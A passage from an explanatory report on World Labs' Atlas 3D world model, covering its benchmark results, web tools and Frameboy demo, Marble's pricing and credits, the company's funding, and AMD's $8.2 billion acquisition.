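However, Atlas received the exact path as camera poses, and the other models only a description in ordinary film terms. An instruction like "move left, then turn right" doesn't specify how far to move or turn, so a model could follow it perfectly and still miss the intended path. World Labs acknowledges that better prompts might have helped some of these models, but defends text as the most common way to describe camera movements.

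The test is still useful to a filmmaker, because accepting exact camera poses is a real advantage of Atlas. But the test can't show how much of the result came from that input and how much from the quality of the model. A comparison with other models that accept camera poses, starting with RTFM, would have shown this. The test also didn't measure which video looked better.

World Labs doesn't report the number of votes. If there were 100 independent votes, a score of 75% would have a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points, so even the narrowest win would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

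### The reconstruction test

In the other test, Atlas and five open-source models received a few images of a scene and their camera poses, and had to predict the 3D position of every pixel. World Labs ran the rival models itself under the same conditions.

The error is the distance between the predicted point and the true one, as a share of the true point's distance from the camera. By the usual definition, the average over N pixels is:

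error = (1/N) Σᵢ |p̂ᵢ − pᵢ| / |pᵢ|

Here p̂ᵢ is the predicted position and pᵢ the true one. World Labs gives the results in thousandths, so Atlas's average of 25.3 is about 2.5%. The table compares Atlas with two of the five rivals. Rival A has the next-best average, and Rival B does best on Tanks and Temples.

| Dataset | Scenes | Atlas | Rival A | Rival B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DTU | Small objects | 8.6 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
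| ETH3D | Buildings, rooms and outdoor areas | 9.3 | 18.7 | 11.4 |
| KITTI | Streets, filmed from a car | 60.0 | 60.2 | 101.4 |
| NRGBD | Mostly computer-made rooms | 6.5 | 13.3 | 10.5 |
| 7-Scenes | Small indoor spaces | 37.8 | 39.3 | 45.2 |
| Tanks and Temples | Large objects, buildings and halls | 42.4 | 42.4 | 40.2 |
| ScanNet | Rooms | 12.4 | 15.7 | 36.6 |
| Average | | 25.3 | 28.7 | 36.4 |

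Atlas's average error is about 12% lower than Rival A's, and Atlas has the lowest error of all six models on every dataset except Tanks and Temples. There it ties with Rival A, and Rival B's error is slightly lower, by about 2 centimetres for a point 10 metres away. World Labs' statement that Atlas outperforms the best specialised open-source models therefore holds except on that dataset.

The average depends heavily on a few difficult datasets. Rival B beats Rival A on four of the seven but has a much worse average because it does so badly on KITTI and ScanNet. On KITTI, Atlas has almost no lead over Rival A. A 6% error there would misplace a car 20 metres away by 1.2 metres.

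A model can do well on a test partly because it saw the same scenes in training. World Labs hasn't published Atlas's training data, so outsiders can't check for this.

The test scores only pixels in the supplied images, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of hidden surfaces, such as the back of a sofa, or the quality of the finished splats. It also supplied the camera poses, which someone with ordinary phone photographs would have to estimate. The results are good evidence that Atlas can recover visible geometry, but they don't show how accurate a whole downloaded room will be.

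### Viewfinder, Chisel and the other tools

Until November, only selected partners and testers could use Atlas. World Labs now offers it through several web tools, an API and a connection to Blender. 爱范儿's *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城* (2026), a hands-on test by the Chinese technology site known in English as ifanr, describes the four web tools:

- Viewfinder turns one or more images into a scene. It accepts up to 64 inputs and exports video or splats.
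- Chisel builds a scene from simple shapes, as Marble's tool of the same name does. An AI agent now places the shapes, working from text, images, documents, web pages or existing 3D models.
- Relight changes the lighting of splats and adds shadows.
- Splat to Mesh converts splats into a textured mesh for game engines.

The last tool, which produces a textured mesh, addresses a September complaint from a Hacker News commenter, who called Atlas useless for planning game levels because it produced splats without collision surfaces. But a textured mesh isn't necessarily a clean collider, and World Labs has published no measurements of the mesh's quality. Foroudian (2026), in *World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation*, recommends Atlas mainly for early-stage work until users know more about costs and mesh quality.

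In Viewfinder, the user places a picture in a 3D workspace, moves a virtual camera to a new position and renders the view. According to 爱范儿, this takes about a minute. Atlas needs parallax to estimate depth, so turning the camera on the spot isn't enough. If the camera moves 20 centimetres sideways, an object that was 1 metre straight ahead shifts by about 11 degrees, while one 5 metres ahead shifts by only about 2. If the camera only turns, both shift by the same angle, so the shift can't be used to work out their distance.

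The new frames collect in a strip at the bottom of the screen. Once there are enough, the user can have Atlas make a video or a full set of splats, which takes about 15 minutes. Making ten extra views of a living room and then the splats would take roughly 25 minutes, whereas World Labs estimates five minutes for a Marble world. With Atlas, though, the user can check and choose the hidden parts of the room before they become 3D.

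### A Chongqing alley from one prompt

爱范儿 tested Chisel with a prompt describing an alley in Chongqing, a Chinese city built on steep hills. The prompt included a rainy night, stone steps, old apartment blocks with neon signs and clotheslines, and a train passing through a building in the distance.

Atlas made a reference picture in about a minute. The agent, which runs on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, then followed a six-step plan for about 30 minutes. It built the blocks and the railway, added balconies and 15 neon signs, and checked the view from each camera. It found a railway pier floating 8.25 metres above the ground and corrected it. It also lowered some buildings to keep the train in view.

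The finished layout had 38 steps, five apartment blocks on each side and a train of three carriages. The reviewer chose a rainy, dark-blue night from several suggested styles, and Atlas rendered the scene from all the camera positions at once. 爱范儿 reports eight unobstructed positions in the layout but twelve in the final set of pictures. The pictures showed window cages, T-shirts on the lines and neon reflections on the wet steps.

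This is a more promising way to control numbers and positions than the text prompts in Pyae's study, where one participant couldn't reliably get just one table. An agent can count the steps it builds and move one block without changing the others. But 爱范儿 didn't report whether all 38 steps were still there after rendering or how the scene looked as splats, and it described only one finished scene from a text prompt.

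Atlas probably receives depth maps of the blocks from each camera position. If so, a box hidden from one camera can still be visible from another, which is an improvement on Marble's Chisel, which uses a single panorama camera. World Labs promises that walls stay in place when the style changes but has published no measurements of this.

World Labs co-founder Ben Mildenhall described the same division of work, 爱范儿 reported. A coding agent sets out the rough geometry and Atlas generates the final images, because producing fine visual detail entirely with code is still expensive. World Labs therefore also connects Atlas to the coding agents Codex and Claude Code.

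Hang Chu of Viggle, a competitor, was less impressed. Chu published a side-by-side comparison of Atlas with Viggle's JST-2, which generates 3D content directly, and questioned the extra time Atlas needs to turn views into splats. Chu has a product to promote, but the 15-minute wait in 爱范儿's test supports the point about time.

### Frameboy, the real-time version

A week before opening Atlas to everyone, World Labs released a demonstration of a faster version that removes most of the waiting. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) presents this version, which runs on graphics chips in the cloud and streams images to the user's browser as they move the camera.

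At its maximum of 15 frames a second, Frameboy produces a picture about every 67 milliseconds. 凤凰网科技's *李飞飞World Labs团队发布Frameboy* (2026), a report from a Chinese news portal, cautions that not every scene will reach this rate. Even so, someone planning a shot in a living room can move through the room until they find the angle they want, instead of setting four camera positions, waiting for a one-minute render, changing one position and waiting again.

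Frameboy offers a fixed selection of scenes. When a scene starts from a single picture, Atlas first generates several other views of the place, which the fast version uses as spatial context. For famous landmarks, World Labs supplied photographs taken from several positions. Users can also build their own scenes in Viewfinder and switch on Frameboy there to explore them.

Frameboy has the same form as the RTFM demonstration, but World Labs says Atlas is much larger and was trained on orders of magnitude more data. RTFM mainly filled in views between existing pictures, whereas Atlas can create a scene from one image or a caption.

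In this mode, Frameboy is a frame generator because the streamed frames don't form a 3D file. The pictures in its context help keep the room the same, but World Labs hasn't published a test in which someone leaves a room and returns much later. The company says Frameboy needs a powerful server and "is not cheap" compared with rendering on the user's device. A finished splat file avoids this expense, so Frameboy is best suited to choosing a view or checking a scene before making the splats.

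### What has become of Marble

World Labs wrote in September that Atlas would power future versions of Marble. The next day, a Hacker News commenter who called Marble "our current product" said Atlas would complement it. Neither statement suggests that World Labs planned to close Marble or includes a commitment to keep the existing version running.

Two days before Atlas opened, World Labs still directed readers of Marble's launch post to the Marble website. By 16 November, the World Labs home page had a "Build with Atlas" button, and its API link led to Atlas's developer page instead of the earlier platform. Marble's name still appeared in the description of community projects and in a slogan at the bottom of the page, "Build the future with Marble", above a link about Atlas.

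This shows where World Labs wants new users to go, but not that Marble has closed, since a company can remove a link and leave the service running. World Labs doesn't say on its home page whether the Marble website, the World API and users' saved worlds will remain available, or on what terms.

The "Marble 2" interface in *From Video to Digital Twin* has functions that resemble Atlas more than the original Marble, so World Labs may have used the name for an interface to Atlas. The study also shows that a platform account didn't guarantee access to the old model.

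The two products don't cover exactly the same work:

| | Marble | Atlas's web tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | A panorama | Separate views with camera poses |
| Photos of one real place | Up to 8 | Up to 64 |
| Choosing hidden areas | Mostly by editing the panorama | By rendering views from new positions |
| Time to make splats | About 5 minutes in total | About 15 minutes after rendering the views |
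| Joining finished worlds | Composer | No separate tool listed |
| Collision surfaces | Automatic collider mesh | Splat to Mesh, with no separate collider tool listed |

Marble is still useful for someone who wants a quick room with a collider, while Atlas is worth trying for copying a real place from many photographs. Programs that request worlds through the World API may need changes beyond a new API key to switch to Atlas, because it works with individual views and camera poses.

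Until World Labs announces its plans, the safest option for Marble users is to download any world they want to keep. Splat and mesh files will work in other software even if the website closes. Users on the free plan can't export their worlds, so they would have to subscribe first.

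## Prices, funding and the sale to AMD

The cheapest plan that lets users download their own Marble worlds costs $20 a month, and commercial rights start at $35. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported four plans at launch, and World Labs' *Subscriptions & billing* still lists those four, each with as many worlds as at launch.

| Plan | Price per month | Worlds per month, at most | What it allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
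| Free | $0 | 4 | Worlds from text, one image or a panorama |
| Standard | $20 | 12 | Also several images, video and 3D layouts; editing; export |
| Pro | $35 | 25 | Also commercial rights, expansion, enhanced video and high-quality meshes |
| Max | $95 | 75 | All features, for people who make many worlds |

An architect who wants to use a world in paid work therefore needs Pro, even though Standard includes the tools for making, editing and exporting it.

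The number of worlds applies only if users spend all their credits on basic ones. A world made from a single image costs 1,580 credits (80 for the input and 1,500 for the generation). Standard includes 20,000 credits a month, enough for 12 such worlds. The remaining 1,040 credits expire at the end of the month. In World Labs' example of a more elaborate world, a user starts from several images, edits the panorama twice and expands the world once, for a total of 3,900 credits. The expansion alone costs 2,000, more than generating a new world.

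World Labs' help page doesn't give the number of credits in the Pro plan. But 25 basic worlds would use 39,500 credits, so the plan probably includes about 40,000, enough for ten of the elaborate worlds.

### The price of one large world

Programmers need separate credits for the World API because credits bought for the Marble website don't work with it, according to World Labs' *Pricing*. API credits cost $1 per 1,250, with a minimum purchase of $5, and don't expire.

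Marble 1.1 Plus is the most expensive model. Its largest world, with five added "cubes" of space at the older rate of 300 credits each, would cost 1,500 + 5 × 300 = 3,000 credits, which is also the maximum in the current documentation. That is $2.40 through the API, or $3 at the Standard plan's rate of $1 per 1,000 credits.

These are the API prices for someone who supplies a finished panorama:

| Request | Credits | Price |
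| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft world | 150 | $0.12 |
| Marble 1.0 or 1.1 world | 1,500 | $1.20 |
| Largest Marble 1.1 Plus world | 3,000 | $2.40 |
| High-quality mesh of one world | 3,500 | $2.80 |

Exporting a mesh costs more than generating any world. The price covers both the textured and vertex-coloured versions, and users can download them again for free. Exporting splats as a PLY file is also free.

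World Labs also publishes cost figures for successful requests to Marble 1.1 Plus up to 25 June 2026. The average was $1.71, but few worlds cost close to that. Half of the requests cost $1.28 (1,600 credits) or less, so those worlds probably got no added space. At least a quarter cost $2.46 (3,080 credits) or more, which matches the full charge for extra space plus 80 credits for making a panorama. Buyers can therefore expect most worlds to cost either about $1.28 or about $2.46.

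At these rates, a robotics laboratory would pay roughly $1,280 to generate a thousand kitchens with Marble 1.1. Failed attempts also cost money, so a filmmaker who keeps one world in five pays about $6.40 for each usable one, far less than an artist's daily wage. The artists who repaired Marble's worlds for *Final Twist* almost certainly cost far more than the worlds did.

A large batch of requests can push an account's balance below zero. The API rejects new requests when the balance is too low, but it still charges for those it has already accepted, and World Labs bills the difference at the end of the month. Turning off automatic top-ups doesn't prevent this, so a laboratory that leaves a program running overnight should set its own limit.

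Atlas is harder to budget for because World Labs' explanation of API charges covers the Marble models but gives no rate for Atlas. The company says each charge depends largely on the computing power used, and Atlas takes longer than Marble to make splats. This suggests a higher price, but waiting time is a poor guide to computing costs because a job may be queued or running on slower chips.

### Users and revenue

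World Labs appears not to have published how many people use Marble, how many worlds they have made, how many customers pay or how much revenue the company earns. Its posts on the February funding and the sale to AMD don't include these figures, and neither do two news reports on the sale, *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion* (Oreskovic, 2026) and *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B* (Deutscher, 2026). According to Oreskovic, the companies also didn't disclose the number of employees.

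The case studies show that Marble has had some professional users, and the record of API costs shows that programs were requesting worlds from Marble 1.1 Plus by June 2026, but neither indicates the size of the business.

Contrary Research's *World Labs*, a profile of the company written for investors, cites a projection that demand for large-scale 3D generation will grow by 24% a year from 2025 to 2032, a 4.5-fold increase in seven years. The projection covers the whole market, and World Labs could still lose customers while that market grows, for example to Tencent's generator, which anyone can download and run.

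### The $1 billion round

World Labs announced on 18 February 2026 that it had raised $1 billion from investors including AMD, Autodesk, Emerson Collective, Fidelity Management & Research Company, NVIDIA and Sea. Autodesk, which makes design software for architects, engineers and film studios, invested $200 million and took on an advisory role.

World Labs said it was focused on "accelerating our mission to advance spatial intelligence" through world models for storytelling, creativity, robotics and scientific discovery, but it gave no budget for any of these.

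It also gave no valuation. Deutscher puts it at $5 billion but doesn't specify whether this includes the new money. If it does, the investors in this round bought a fifth of the company; otherwise they bought a sixth, and the company was worth $6 billion after the round.

Chipmakers had another reason to invest, because companies that train large models need a lot of chips. AMD's *Investing in World Labs* (2026) says that World Labs was expanding its computing on AMD's Instinct chips and that AMD was helping to make the models run well on them. RTFM, World Labs' frame generator, runs on an NVIDIA H100. Part of the investment could therefore return to the chipmakers as sales, either directly or through cloud companies that rent out their chips. This means a chipmaker can accept a lower return on its shares than an investor with nothing to sell.

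### What World Labs did after the round

World Labs did more for creative work than for any other use. Within two months of the announcement it had added Marble 1.1 and 1.1 Plus, and that April it released Spark 2.0 for streaming large worlds. Atlas and its tools followed in the autumn.

These tools should also interest Autodesk's customers, but World Labs' home page names Blender, a free competitor to Autodesk's 3D programs, as an example of the existing software that Atlas works with. This doesn't mean the partnership with Autodesk has failed, since joint research can take years to reach a product, and Blender's open code makes it easy for any company to support.

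World Labs bought SceniX, a robotics team, in July. In Li, Li and Casado (2026), *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*, Fei-Fei Li and SceniX co-founder Yunzhu Li discuss the reasons for the purchase with Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in World Labs. One theme is that training robots may require a fundamentally different approach from training language models, which would explain why World Labs bought simulation specialists instead of relying on better scene generation alone.

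Science has received the least visible attention. World Labs' *Research & Insights* lists posts from late July to mid-November 2026 on robot training, Atlas, Frameboy and the sale to AMD, but none on scientific discovery. The company may have unpublished projects, and nine months is a short time for scientific research. Still, the work it has shown fits the order AMD described in March, with creative uses first and robotics building on them.

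### Why AMD bought World Labs

On 28 September 2026, seven months after the funding round, World Labs (2026) announced that it had agreed to join AMD. The price was about $8.2 billion, all in AMD stock. Lilly (2026), in *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*, calls it AMD's second-largest acquisition. The largest was Xilinx, a maker of customisable chips widely used in robots, which AMD bought for $50 billion in 2022, according to Deutscher.

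AMD announced on Monday 16 November that it had completed its purchase of World Labs, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) confirms that the deal closed. AMD had expected to finish by the end of the year but needed only seven weeks. It took over World Labs four days after Atlas opened to everyone.

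AMD's main reason for acquiring World Labs was to learn what future AI models will need from its chips. AMD argued that reasoning, robotics and simulation make different demands on computing, and that World Labs' researchers can help it plan for them (Gibson, 2026, *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute*).

This makes sense because chips take years to design, so a chipmaker has to guess which programs people will want to run when the chips are ready. When Atlas works from a hundred images instead of three, for example, the chip has to store and move much more data, and extra computing speed won't help much if the memory can't keep up. Engineers who learn about this bottleneck early can design for it, while a company that only sells chips may not hear about it until customers complain.

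AMD also competes with NVIDIA, which has its own world models. Oreskovic describes the purchase as a way for AMD to compete better as both expand into AI for robots and other machines. AMD already sells chips for robots, so World Labs' simulation work could help it attract robotics companies as customers.

Li explained the sale in terms of resources, writing that AI without a focused hardware effort is "hobbled in efficiency" (Dina, 2026, *AMD agrees to buy Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs for $8.2bn in stock*). World Labs and AMD had been working together since 2025, first on training models and running them efficiently on AMD's chips. Models like Frameboy are expensive to run, so having an owner that supplies both chips and engineers is a practical advantage.

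### Li's new role and the promise of open models

Li is now AMD's executive vice president and chief scientist, and reports to its chief executive, Lisa Su. World Labs said that Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall would continue to lead the team with Li. The announcement doesn't mention Christoph Lassner, the fourth co-founder. Evertiq reports that the team will continue its work on foundation models and collaborate with AMD's engineers on future hardware, software and systems.

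In the announcement, World Labs also committed to "widely accessible open models". In AI, an open model is usually one whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download and run. But companies use the word loosely, and a model can be widely accessible through a website without its weights being available to download. World Labs didn't specify in the announcement which models it would release, when, or under what licence.

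AMD has a commercial reason to keep the promise. It makes money from chips, so a free model that runs well on them could increase sales, whereas a company that sells access to a model would be giving its product away. Open weights wouldn't necessarily reveal the training data, but they would let researchers test things World Labs hasn't explained about Marble, such as whether the same seed gives the same world and at what stage the model loses the geometry in a set of photographs.

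AMD's stated reasons for buying World Labs concern the company's researchers and future models. Neither Gibson's report on the agreement nor the reports by Evertiq and EconoTimes on its completion mention Marble, so it is unclear how long World Labs will keep the product running.

### What the prices say about expectations

If the $5 billion valuation is right and included the new money, World Labs' price rose 64% in seven months, and Autodesk's $200 million would have become about $328 million in AMD stock. If the valuation didn't include the new money, the increase was about 37%, and Autodesk's stake would be worth about $273 million. Neither estimate accounts for any shares World Labs issued between the round and the sale, for example to pay for SceniX. NVIDIA, a competitor of AMD, presumably made a similar percentage gain, also in AMD stock.

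The increase shows that AMD expected more from World Labs in September than investors had in February, or that it could profit from the company in ways that they couldn't. A price can also be high even when the buyer expects to fail. Suppose AMD thought that World Labs had a 10% chance of adding $100 billion to its value and would otherwise add nothing. The expected value would be

0.1 × $100 billion = $10 billion

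and $8.2 billion would look like a good deal, although AMD would be 90% sure of losing its money. Nobody outside AMD knows its actual estimate, but this is why a large purchase doesn't require much confidence in the current product.

Unless Marble has a great many subscribers, subscriptions can explain only a small part of the price AMD paid for World Labs. A Max subscriber pays $1,140 a year, so about 72,000 of them would bring in $82 million a year, or 1% of that price. World Labs may have other income from large customers and the API, but AMD said it bought the company for its researchers' expertise.

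AMD knew more than the public, because it had worked with World Labs' models for over a year and could presumably see confidential figures before it signed. Its willingness to pay $8.2 billion is some evidence that the research looked promising to those who knew it well. But AMD was not a neutral judge. It had already invested in World Labs in the February round and an earlier one, and Li has described Su as a friend and early investor.

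Even a neutral buyer's price would cover everything, including the researchers, Atlas, the robotics work and the advantage over NVIDIA, so it can't show whether a Marble kitchen has the right dimensions or a usable surface behind the sofa. Renewal rates would be more informative, because studios that keep paying $35 after the first month presumably find Marble's worlds useful. World Labs could publish how many renew.
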